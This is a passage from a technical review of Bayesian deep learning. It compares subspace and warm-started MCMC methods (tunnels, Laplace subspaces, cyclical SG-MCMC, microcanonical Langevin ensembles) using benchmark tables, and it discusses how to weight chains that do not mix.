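The sideways directions have to turn as the curve bends. A standard method, the Frenet–Serret frame, computes them from higher derivatives of the curve. It fails where a derivative is zero, and the directions can suddenly flip where the curve starts bending the other way, so a tiny change in $t$ could lead to very different weights. Dold and colleagues instead carry the directions along the curve, rotating them only as much as needed to keep them perpendicular to it.

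The simplest prior is uniform in $t$ and Gaussian in the sideways coordinates $\xi$. But equal steps in $t$ can cover very different distances. If the curve moves three times as fast near one end as near the other, a prior uniform in $t$ gives the fast end only a third as much probability per unit of length. The remedy is to make the prior uniform in the distance along the curve:

$$p(t)\propto\lVert b'(t)\rVert.$$

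Bends cause a further distortion, because the sideways lines crowd together on the inside of a curve. In two dimensions, a small patch of the tunnel has area

$$\lVert b'(t)\rVert\,\bigl(1-c(t)\,\xi\bigr)\,dt\,d\xi,$$

where $c$ measures how sharply the curve bends and $\xi$ is the distance towards the inside of the bend. To save computation, Dold and colleagues correct only for the speed, so the prior density remains somewhat higher on the inside of bends.

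Tunnels can also exclude reordered copies of a network. If the biases in each layer are in increasing order at every control point, they stay in that order all along the curve, because each point on it is a weighted average of the control points. A narrow enough tunnel then contains no two networks that differ only in the order of their neurons. Forcing the biases into order slightly reduced validation performance, which suggests that such copies were not a problem in tunnels without this constraint.

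### How well tunnels predict

To isolate the effect of the coordinates, Dold and colleagues sampled around the same path with flat coordinates and with tunnel coordinates, which follow the curve. They used 15 artificial regression datasets with 70 training points each. The two versions predicted about equally well, but the chains in tunnel coordinates agreed better with one another and gave more independent draws, especially in higher dimensions.

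They also compared complete methods on five UCI datasets, using networks with three hidden layers of 16 ReLU neurons. The table shows the LPPD, where higher is better. Full sampling uses the No-U-Turn Sampler on all the weights, as Sommer and colleagues did.

| Dataset | Full sampling | Curve plane | 2-dimensional tunnel | 20-dimensional tunnel | Deep ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airfoil | 0.67 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.34 | −1.09 |
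| Bike sharing | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.14 | −0.94 |
| Concrete | 0.09 | −0.29 | −0.08 | −0.04 | −0.94 |
| Energy | 2.18 | 1.59 | 1.74 | 1.70 | −0.91 |
| Yacht | 2.90 | 1.33 | 0.75 | 1.33 | −0.91 |

On the airfoil data, the 20-dimensional tunnel closed about 43% of the gap between the curve plane and full sampling, although the network has more than 600 weights. The exception was the yacht data, where the large tunnel only matched the plane and the small one did worse. However, the yacht results varied so much between data splits that this ranking means little. Full sampling was clearly better than every subspace method on most of the datasets.

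The tunnels may have improved on the plane for reasons other than their shape. For the plane, the researchers fixed two trained networks, trained only the middle control point and used the No-U-Turn Sampler. For the tunnels, they trained all the control points together and used microcanonical Langevin Monte Carlo. The choice of coordinates hardly affected predictions on the artificial data, so the way they trained the path may explain more of the difference.

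The deep ensemble is a poor baseline for these LPPD values. On the airfoil data, Dold and colleagues report −1.09 for the ensemble, while Sommer and colleagues report 0.19. Sommer and colleagues' networks predict a separate noise level for each input, whereas Dold and colleagues assume the same level for all inputs.

That difference alone would not explain such low scores. A Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1 gives even a perfect prediction a log density of −0.92, and the ensemble scored between −0.94 and −0.91 on four of the five datasets. Its noise level was therefore apparently close to 1, which is as large as the spread of the outcomes, although its typical error on the airfoil data was only 0.30. With a noise level that matched that error, it would have scored about −0.2. The prediction errors on the airfoil data are a fairer comparison. They were 0.18 for the large tunnel, 0.22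 for the plane, 0.30 for the ensemble and 0.15 for full sampling.

Tunnels also need tempering, but larger ones work best at lower temperatures, as expected if the overconfidence comes from leaving out directions. On MNIST, increasing the dimension from 2 to 20 improved the LPPD but not always the accuracy, probably because a wider tunnel includes more weights far from the good networks on the path. A Laplace approximation around one trained network was at least as accurate, but its LPPD was notably worse.

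### Subspaces around a single trained network

Several newer methods choose good directions without looking for a path. Faller and Martin (2026), in *Low Rank Based Subspace Inference for the Laplace Approximation*, start from a Laplace approximation and treat the network as linear near its trained weights. Let $\Psi$ be the covariance of the weights in that approximation and $J$ the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. The uncertainty in the predictions is then

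$$\Sigma=J\Psi J^{\top}.$$

They prove which $K$ directions reproduce $\Sigma$ most closely. If the columns of $U_K$ are the $K$ leading eigenvectors of $\Sigma$, the best directions are the columns of

$$P=\Psi J^{\top}U_K.$$

On datasets small enough for the exact calculation, the full Laplace approximation could be matched closely using fewer than 1% as many directions as the network has weights. For larger networks, the method replaces $\Psi$ with an estimate that takes less compute, and it uses only some of the training inputs.

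Faller and Martin do not temper the posterior. One likely reason is their choice of directions. Edeling and Coveney keep the directions of highest curvature, where the data leave the least uncertainty, whereas Faller and Martin multiply by $\Psi$, which favours directions that the data leave uncertain and that still affect the predictions. Faller and Martin also use up to several hundred directions, far more than the planes and tunnels have.

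The choice of directions often mattered more than their number. On FashionMNIST, a set of small clothing images, the single network had a negative log-likelihood of 0.293. The best version of the method reduced it to 0.248 with 120 directions and did no better with 450. Methods that select individual weights reached only 0.288 with 450. But on the regression datasets, all the methods scored about the same. Even a subspace that reproduces the Laplace approximation perfectly describes only one mode.

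On regression problems, random directions can do about as well as directions chosen by how strongly they affect the network's output. Flynn, Jantre and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Active Subspaces for Scalable Bayesian Inference*, compared the two choices by sampling 16-dimensional subspaces around a trained network. Both gave a negative log-likelihood of 3.02 on the airfoil data and 3.72 on the concrete data. The output-based directions did better on three other datasets, but by no more than 0.05, which is within one standard deviation. Random directions did worse on the energy data when the researchers first compressed the weights into far fewer numbers.

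All these subspaces are flat. Reichlin, Vasco and Kragic (2025), in *Walking on the Fiber*, follow the curved set of good solutions around a trained network:

1. Start several copies at the trained weights, and give each a fixed random direction.
2. Move each copy a small step in its direction.
3. Run a few steps of gradient descent to bring the loss back down, record the weights and return to step 2.

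In a small regression experiment, they ran ten copies for 100 rounds of ten gradient steps each. They then trained an autoencoder, a pair of networks that compress the weights into a few numbers and reconstruct them. It was trained so that the curved trajectories become roughly straight lines in the compressed space. To draw a new sample, they picked a random point on one of these lines and converted it back into weights.

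The procedure has no accept-or-reject step, so the density of the draws depends on the step sizes and the number of gradient steps rather than on the posterior. It can reach varied solutions from a single network, but it doesn't estimate how probable they are.

On MNIST, the method's negative log-likelihood was 0.12, compared with 0.15 for simplexes and 0.17 for a deep ensemble. On FashionMNIST, the ensemble did better, with 0.47 to the method's 0.58. On CIFAR-10, Reichlin and colleagues applied the method only to the last two layers of a ResNet-18. It scored 0.70, better than the other methods they tested. But Izmailov and colleagues had reached about 0.125 on the same data with a deeper network and a principal-component plane, so the baselines were probably weak.

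### The path or just good directions?

A path is not necessary for better predictions. Separate simplexes improved ensembles without connecting their members, and the Laplace subspaces improved image classifiers using only one trained network. The tunnels do use a path, but its ends are free, so their results do not depend on connecting two independently trained modes.

The shape of the region may still matter. In the small regression experiment, Reichlin and colleagues fitted a Gaussian to the weights they had collected. It represented the uncertainty poorly, whereas the curved version worked well. The Gaussian was fitted to the same solutions and could vary along the same directions, so good directions were not enough in this case. This result is evidence for following a curved set of solutions, which can lie entirely around one mode.

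The best evidence for using a path between modes is still the curve plane's lead on CIFAR-100, but that plane includes both a second trained network and the solutions along the curve. None of these studies compares it with sampling a small plane around each endpoint and averaging the predictions, using the same total computation and a separately tuned temperature for each method. That comparison could separate the two effects. If the curve plane still predicted better, the networks between the endpoints would be contributing something that the two neighbourhoods lack.

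## Sampling from several trained networks in parallel

If training has already found several modes, a sampler can start chains from each of the trained networks instead of crossing between modes. Each chain then only has to explore the connected region around its starting point. Unlike the subspace methods, this strategy samples every weight.

### Collecting networks with a cyclical learning rate

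The strategy has two forerunners, which collect several networks from a single training run. On their low-loss curves, Garipov and colleagues had found usefully different networks only a short way from each end. They concluded that varied solutions lie close to any trained network, so a method can look for them without a second endpoint or an explicit curve. Their method, fast geometric ensembling, works like this:

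1. Train a network for about 80% of the usual time.
2. Raise the learning rate so that the weights move away, then lower it so that the loss falls again. One such cycle takes two to four passes through the data.
3. Save the weights when the learning rate is at its lowest, and start the next cycle.
4. Average the predictions of the saved networks.

For ResNet-164 on CIFAR-100, successive saved networks were about 7 apart in weight space. In snapshot ensembles, an older method with cycles of 20 to 40 epochs, they are about 40 apart. Despite the shorter steps, two networks from the same run disagreed on 14.57% of test images, compared with 19.97% for two independently trained networks.

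In the time it takes to train one network, fast geometric ensembling reached a test error of 20.2%, compared with 21.5% for a single network. In three times as long, three runs of the method reached 18.2% and three independent networks reached 18.6%. On CIFAR-10, the independent networks did slightly better (3.8% against 4.0%). Training time is equal in these comparisons, but three runs produce 18 networks, so each prediction takes six times as much computation as with three independent networks.

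Garipov and colleagues also checked the straight lines between successive members. The training loss along these lines was low, even lower than at the members themselves. The method therefore explores a connected region around one solution, and its success does not depend on paths to other modes.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Cyclical Stochastic Gradient MCMC for Bayesian Deep Learning*, turned the learning-rate cycle into a sampler. They started from stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics, which adds Gaussian noise to each training step:

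$$w\leftarrow w-\alpha\,\nabla\tilde U(w)+\sqrt{2\alpha}\;\epsilon.$$

Here $\nabla\tilde U$ is the energy gradient estimated from a small batch of data, and $\epsilon$ has a standard Gaussian distribution. The method has no accept-or-reject step, so the step size $\alpha$ must be small to keep the draws close to the posterior. But small steps trap the chain near one solution. Zhang and colleagues therefore let the step size fall from $\alpha_0$ to nearly zero and then jump back up, $M$ times in $K$ steps:

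$$\alpha_k=\frac{\alpha_0}{2}\left[\cos\left(\frac{\pi\,\mathrm{mod}(k-1,\lceil K/M\rceil)}{\lceil K/M\rceil}\right)+1\right].$$

During the first part of each cycle, the method adds no noise, so it is ordinary training. Near the end, when the steps are small, it adds noise and collects samples. On an artificial density with 25 peaks, four ordinary Langevin chains found only 4 of the peaks, while four cyclical chains found all 25.

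For image classification, Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 for 200 epochs in four cycles and kept three draws from each cycle. They added noise only in the last 10 epochs of each cycle on CIFAR-10 and the last 3 on CIFAR-100. The table shows the test errors on CIFAR-100 for the versions with momentum.

| Method | Total epochs | Test error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Single network | 200 | 22.98 |
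| Ordinary sampler, one chain | 200 | 22.60 |
| Snapshot ensemble | 200 | 20.81 |
| Cyclical sampler, one chain | 200 | 20.50 |
| Ordinary sampler, four chains | 800 | 19.72 |
| Cyclical sampler, four chains | 800 | 19.19 |

The snapshot ensemble, which uses the same cycles without the sampling noise, achieved most of the improvement. Visiting several solutions therefore helped much more than sampling around each one. On ImageNet, a set of over a million photographs, the cyclical sampler and the snapshot ensemble were both 77.1% accurate.

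Test error rose sharply along the straight lines between draws from neighbouring cycles but changed smoothly between draws from an ordinary chain. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that each cycle reaches a different mode. A curved low-loss path could still connect those modes, but the sampler would not be using it, because noise-free training moves the weights from one mode to the next.

The draws also come from a much narrower distribution than the posterior. Zhang and colleagues divided the energy by a temperature of about 0.0045, which is equivalent to counting the prior and every training example about 220 times. When they varied the temperature, predictions were best at 0.1 on CIFAR-10 and 0.01 on CIFAR-100.

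### Starting a chain from each trained network

In *Connecting the Dots*, Sommer and colleagues first train an ordinary deep ensemble and then start a No-U-Turn chain from each member, with the prior unchanged. After 100 warm-up steps, they collect draws from each chain and pool them. Starting from trained weights prevents the failures of chains that begin at random weights, so the researchers could use ReLU networks and keep every chain.

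The table shows the LPPD for networks with two hidden layers of 16 neurons.

| Dataset | Deep ensemble | 10 draws per chain | 100 draws | 1,000 draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airfoil | 0.19 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| Bike sharing | 0.42 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Concrete | −0.08 | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.23 |
| Energy | 1.93 | 1.91 | 1.94 | 2.06 |
| Protein | −1.05 | −0.78 | −0.77 | −0.75 |
| Yacht | 2.55 | 2.97 | 3.00 | 3.08 |

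On the airfoil data, ten draws per chain gave about four fifths of the improvement that 1,000 draws gave. Short runs were less reliable on the concrete data, where the prediction error rose from 0.32 for the ensemble to 0.70 with 100 draws, then fell to 0.31 with 1,000. The error with 100 draws varied greatly between data splits, so one bad split may explain the increase.

The best chains from random starts needed 10,000 warm-up steps, compared with 100 for the chains started from trained networks. But each step of the No-U-Turn Sampler is a whole trajectory, with up to 1,024 gradient evaluations under the default settings. A warm-up of 100 steps can therefore take about 100,000 evaluations, each over the full training set, and the chain may move well away from the trained network before it records its first draw. So although the quick improvement shows that few draws are enough, the chains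 may still need to explore extensively.

### Microcanonical Langevin dynamics

In *Microcanonical Langevin Ensembles*, Sommer and colleagues keep the warm starts and replace the No-U-Turn Sampler with one that moves at constant speed. Its equations of motion are

$$dw=u\,dt,\qquad du=(I-uu^{\top})\left(\frac{\nabla\log p(w\mid D)}{d-1}\,dt+\eta\,dB\right).$$

The unit vector $u$ gives the direction of travel. The gradient turns it towards higher posterior density, and the term $\eta\,dB$ turns it by small random amounts. The matrix $I-uu^{\top}$ removes any component along $u$, so the speed stays constant.

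With very small steps, the chain's long-run distribution is the posterior for any value of $\eta$. The microcanonical sampler does not need the noise to get the right distribution, whereas Hamiltonian Monte Carlo has to redraw its momentum. The noise does help the microcanonical sampler reach new parts of weight space.

Sommer and colleagues leave out the accept-or-reject step because it requires more computation in large networks. The squared energy error of a move grows in proportion to the number of weights, so the steps must shrink to keep the acceptance rate constant. Without the accept-or-reject step, a finite step size slightly distorts the sampled distribution, and a longer run does not remove this error. Sommer and colleagues limit the error by adjusting the step size until the variance of the energy error per weight matches a target.

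Each chain follows the same schedule:

1. Start at the trained weights, with the optimiser's learning rate as the step size.
2. Run 40,000 steps while adjusting the step size. The target for the energy error falls from 0.5 to 0.1, so the chain moves more freely at first and more accurately later.
3. Use 5,000 steps to measure how much the weights vary, and set $\eta$ accordingly.
4. Use another 5,000 steps to refine $\eta$ from the correlation between successive positions.
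5. Run 10,000 sampling steps, and keep every tenth or hundredth position.

The sampler needs two gradient evaluations per step, or 120,000 per chain. With 100 warm-up steps and 1,000 draws, the No-U-Turn Sampler can need about 1.1 million. The next table compares the two samplers on the same six datasets. The sampling times exclude the time spent training the ensemble.

| Dataset | Training (min) | No-U-Turn (min) | Microcanonical (min) | LPPD, ensemble | LPPD, No-U-Turn | LPPD, microcanonical |
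|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airfoil | 0.62 | 2.25 | 0.84 | 0.02 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Bike sharing | 5.67 | 48.29 | 5.40 | 0.39 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| Concrete | 0.33 | 1.56 | 0.77 | −0.07 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Energy | 0.39 | 1.11 | 0.75 | 1.23 | 2.07 | 2.30 |
| Protein | 12.37 | 152.85 | 19.50 | −1.02 | −0.76 | −0.75 |
| Yacht | 0.16 | 0.58 | 0.64 | 1.62 | 2.67 | 2.86 |

Sampling was eight to nine times faster on the two largest datasets, but slightly slower on the yacht data, where the No-U-Turn Sampler presumably stopped most of its trajectories early. A fixed number of evaluations also makes the running time predictable and lets parallel chains finish together.

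How much sampling improves on a deep ensemble depends on how good the ensemble is. On the airfoil data, the ensemble scored 0.19 in the 2024 study and 0.02 in the 2025 study, although both used ReLU networks with the same layers. With the No-U-Turn Sampler, the two studies' scores were almost the same (0.58 and 0.56). Sampling therefore appears to add more in the later study mainly because the trained networks were worse to begin with.

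### Small batches and larger networks

The microcanonical sampler computes the gradient over the full training set at every step, which is too slow for large datasets. Sommer, Diao and colleagues (2026), in *Can Microcanonical Langevin Dynamics Leverage Mini-Batch Gradient Noise?*, use small batches instead. A gradient from a small batch is already noisy, so they drop the $\eta\,dB$ term and use that noise as the source of randomness.

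In the limit of small steps, the method provably leaves the posterior unchanged if the gradient noise is Gaussian and equally strong in all directions. Real gradient noise is much stronger for some weights than for others, which biases the samples. To correct for this, the method keeps a running estimate of the noise in each weight's gradient and rescales the weights so that the noise becomes roughly equal.

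Rescaling reduced the bias from 0.245 to 0.038 on an artificial ten-dimensional Gaussian with unequal noise. Bias here means the squared error in the average of each squared coordinate, relative to that quantity's variance. The bias was 0.0001 with full gradients, so rescaling still leaves considerable error.

On the airfoil data, the full-gradient version had an LPPD of 0.67. The rescaled sampler, which uses small batches, scored 0.44 with the same number of steps and 0.63 with the same number of passes through the data. Small batches therefore save less computation overall than the lower computation per step suggests.

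The method diverged on an image classifier with 428,000 weights, so Sommer and colleagues added a safeguard. The sampler tracks the size of its energy errors. If a step's error exceeds the 98th percentile, the sampler returns to the previous weights and sets the velocity to zero. It also shortens its steps after large errors and lengthens them after small ones. The safeguard resembles an accept-or-reject step but does not use the probabilities that would make the draws exact.

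With these changes, the sampler works on networks with millions of weights. The table shows results for a ResNet-18 (11 million weights) on CIFAR-10 and an image transformer (22 million weights) on Imagenette, a small subset of ImageNet. Every method averages several networks or chains.

| Method | CIFAR-10 accuracy (%) | CIFAR-10 LPPD | Imagenette accuracy (%) | Imagenette LPPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
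| Deep ensemble | 89.95 | −0.303 | 76.88 | −0.986 |
| Cyclical sampler | 91.40 | −0.258 | 76.38 | −0.782 |
| Stochastic-gradient HMC | 91.04 | −0.291 | 75.78 | −0.784 |
| Microcanonical, small batches | 91.35 | −0.260 | 77.32 | −0.771 |

The microcanonical and cyclical samplers performed about equally well on CIFAR-10, but the microcanonical sampler is easier to tune. On a small language model with 10.8 million weights, it improved on the deep ensemble at every initial step size tested, across four orders of magnitude. Stochastic-gradient Hamiltonian Monte Carlo did much worse when the step size was poorly chosen.

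### Reusing what the optimiser has measured

A sampler works badly with a single step size if the loss is steep in some directions and almost flat in others. A preconditioner gives each weight its own scale, but a sampler usually needs a long warm-up to find these scales. In *Guiding Posterior Exploration with Optimizer-Derived Geometry*, Schlager, Sommer and colleagues (2026) take the scales from the optimiser that trained the network.

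AdamW keeps a running average $\nu_j$ of the squared gradient for each weight $j$. Schlager and colleagues use it to set a mass

$$m_j=\sqrt{\nu_j}+\epsilon,$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small constant. The sampler divides each weight's movement by its mass, so weights with large gradients take smaller steps. In a quadratic basin, the ideal mass matrix would be the Hessian, which makes all directions equally steep. The squared gradients are a rough substitute that needs no extra computation. Schlager and colleagues also tried the final gradient and AdamW's running average of the gradient itself.

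Giving each weight its own mass made the sampler unstable on several datasets, so the masses were averaged within each layer. In a small convolutional network, the first and last layers had the largest masses, so their weights took the smallest steps. This fits the earlier finding that chains move least in those layers.

On CIFAR-10, a deep ensemble reached 90.2% accuracy. Stochastic-gradient Hamiltonian Monte Carlo started from the same networks reached 91.5% with equal masses and 91.6% with the best masses based on optimiser statistics. Sampling thus produced almost all of the improvement in accuracy. The optimiser statistics contributed more to the improvement in LPPD, which was −0.305 for the ensemble, −0.264 with equal masses and −0.258 with the best optimiser-based masses. On the protein data, the corresponding values were −0.717, −0.643 and −0.600.

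Unequal masses did not help on a transformer with 10.8 million weights that predicts text one character at a time. Its perplexity, a measure of how poorly the model predicts the next character, fell from 4.37 for the ensemble to 4.26 with equal masses and to 4.28 to 4.29 with unequal masses. The gap of 0.02 to 0.03 between equal and unequal masses is about as large as the standard errors.

Starting chains from trained networks has the main practical benefit of letting them skip the warm-up and tolerate a wider range of step sizes. Dropping 5,000 warm-up steps from a run with 10,000 sampling steps reduces its computation by a third. But the early draws then depend heavily on the trained weights, so good predictions do not show that a chain has reached the posterior distribution, even within its own region.

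Gains over a deep ensemble can also be very small. *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?* (2026) compares two warm-started samplers on 30 tabular classification datasets. The small-batch microcanonical sampler improved the LPPD by 0.07% to 0.42% on average, depending on network size and the amount of data. A version of stochastic-gradient Hamiltonian Monte Carlo that adapts its masses usually made the predictions worse. An extensive search found no settings that let this second sampler move without reducing performance.

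### Pooling chains that never meet

The usual way to combine the chains is to give each one the same weight. This is correct if every chain samples the whole posterior. If each stays in its own region, the Bayesian model average requires a different calculation. Let $\pi_r$ be the posterior probability of region $r$ and $p_r$ the average prediction within it. Then

$$p(y\mid x,D)=\sum_r \pi_r\,p_r(y\mid x).$$

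Pooling $K$ chains with equal weight replaces $\pi_r$ with $K_r/K$, the share of chains that started in region $r$.

Take again the case in which one region, A, holds 90% of the posterior probability but attracts only half the chains, and let region B hold the other 10%. Suppose networks in A give an image a 90% chance of showing a cat, and networks in B give it 20%. The correct average is

$$0.9\times0.9+0.1\times0.2=0.83.$$

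The pooled chains predict 0.55 instead. Adding more chains does not help, because it only brings the split closer to half and half.

Only movement between the regions can correct the weights. Suppose A holds 90% of the posterior probability and a chain in B takes 10,000 steps on average to cross into A. A correct sampler must take 90,000 steps on average to cross back, because in the long run it crosses equally often in each direction. If half the chains start in each region, about 66% of the draws come from A after runs of 10,000 steps, and 86% after runs of 100,000. If crossings are a hundred times rarer, only about 50% come from A after 10,000 steps. So even when training has found every region, the accuracy of the weights depends on whether the sampler can use the connections between them.

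Zhang and colleagues recognise the problem and give the correct formula for combining cycles. To estimate a region's weight, they use the harmonic mean of the likelihoods of its draws,

$$\left[\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\frac{1}{p(D\mid w^{(s)})}\right]^{-1}.$$

The harmonic mean of the likelihoods in a region does not estimate the region's posterior probability $\pi_r$. If $P_r$ is the prior probability of the region, the average of $1/p(D\mid w)$ over posterior draws from it approaches $P_r/(\pi_r\,p(D))$. The harmonic mean therefore approaches $\pi_r\,p(D)/P_r$, which is the average likelihood under the prior within the region and does not account for the region's prior probability. If the likelihood is the same everywhere in A and B but A has nine times the prior probability, the two regions get equal weights instead of 90% and 10%. A few draws with very low likelihoods can also dominate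 the estimate.

Zhang and colleagues found that all the draws in their experiments had similarly high likelihoods, and they suggest using equal weights for simplicity. Similar likelihoods alone do not justify equal weights, since the regions may have very different volumes.

Another option is to choose the weights by how well the chains predict. *Stacking for Non-mixing Bayesian Computations* (2020) argues that equal weighting has no general justification and that its results can depend strongly on the starting points. It proposes weights $a_k$ that are non-negative, add up to 1 and maximise

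$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\sum_{k=1}^{K}a_k\,p_k(y_i\mid x_i),$$

where $p_k$ is the prediction of chain $k$ for example $i$ when that example is left out of the data. The paper tests this on several kinds of model, including Bayesian neural networks.

Stacking has a different goal from the Bayesian average, so region B can receive most of the weight if it predicts the left-out examples better, even though it has only 10% of the posterior probability. *Bayesian Workflow* (2020), a guide to applied Bayesian statistics, notes that stacking works roughly like discarding chains stuck in improbable modes, and that the result need not match full Bayesian inference even with unlimited data.

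The weights given to the regions do not matter if the regions contain the same functions, as they do when their networks differ only in the order of their hidden units. If the functions differ, a high log pointwise predictive density (LPPD) shows that the mixture predicts well but cannot confirm that the weights are right. A mixture with the wrong weights may even predict better than the exact posterior average if the model or prior is poor.

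### How much of the gain needs connectivity?

Several chains can improve on a single network by averaging over different starting points or by exploring around each one. Only exploration requires connected solutions, and these can all lie near one starting point. In *Microcanonical Langevin Ensembles*, Sommer and colleagues report results that help separate the two effects. The table shows the LPPD for a single trained network, one chain, a deep ensemble and several chains. The figures for single networks and single chains are averages.

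| Data and network | Weights | One network | One chain | Deep ensemble | Several chains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ionosphere, fully connected | 850 | −0.404 | −0.168 | −0.309 | −0.167 |
| Income, fully connected | 2,386 | −0.334 | −0.315 | −0.318 | −0.313 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 7,452 | −0.299 | −0.209 | −0.179 | −0.129 |
| FashionMNIST, convolutional | 7,452 | −0.725 | −0.684 | −0.486 | −0.430 |
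| FashionMNIST, larger convolutional | 61,706 | −0.361 | −0.225 | −0.227 | −0.216 |
| IMDB reviews, attention-based | 55,778 | −0.591 | −0.583 | −0.562 | −0.481 |

The balance differs widely between tasks. On the ionosphere radar data, a single chain achieved almost all of the gain. With the smaller network on FashionMNIST, a single chain achieved only about 14% of the gain, while the deep ensemble achieved 81% without sampling. On the film reviews, neither a single chain nor the deep ensemble helped much alone, but combining sampling with ensembling improved the LPPD considerably.

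With the larger network on FashionMNIST, one chain achieved about 94% of the gain. This fits the idea that spare capacity widens the region a chain can explore, so a single start reaches more of the useful functions. But this comparison covers only one pair of networks, and one chain did even better on the ionosphere network, which has far fewer weights.

Several chains together also produce more draws than one chain, so comparing them may exaggerate the value of extra starting points. But Wiese and colleagues found that a single chain did far worse than many chains on the yacht data even with equal numbers of draws. At least on that dataset, one chain did not find the functions that the others contributed, whether or not a low-loss path led to them.
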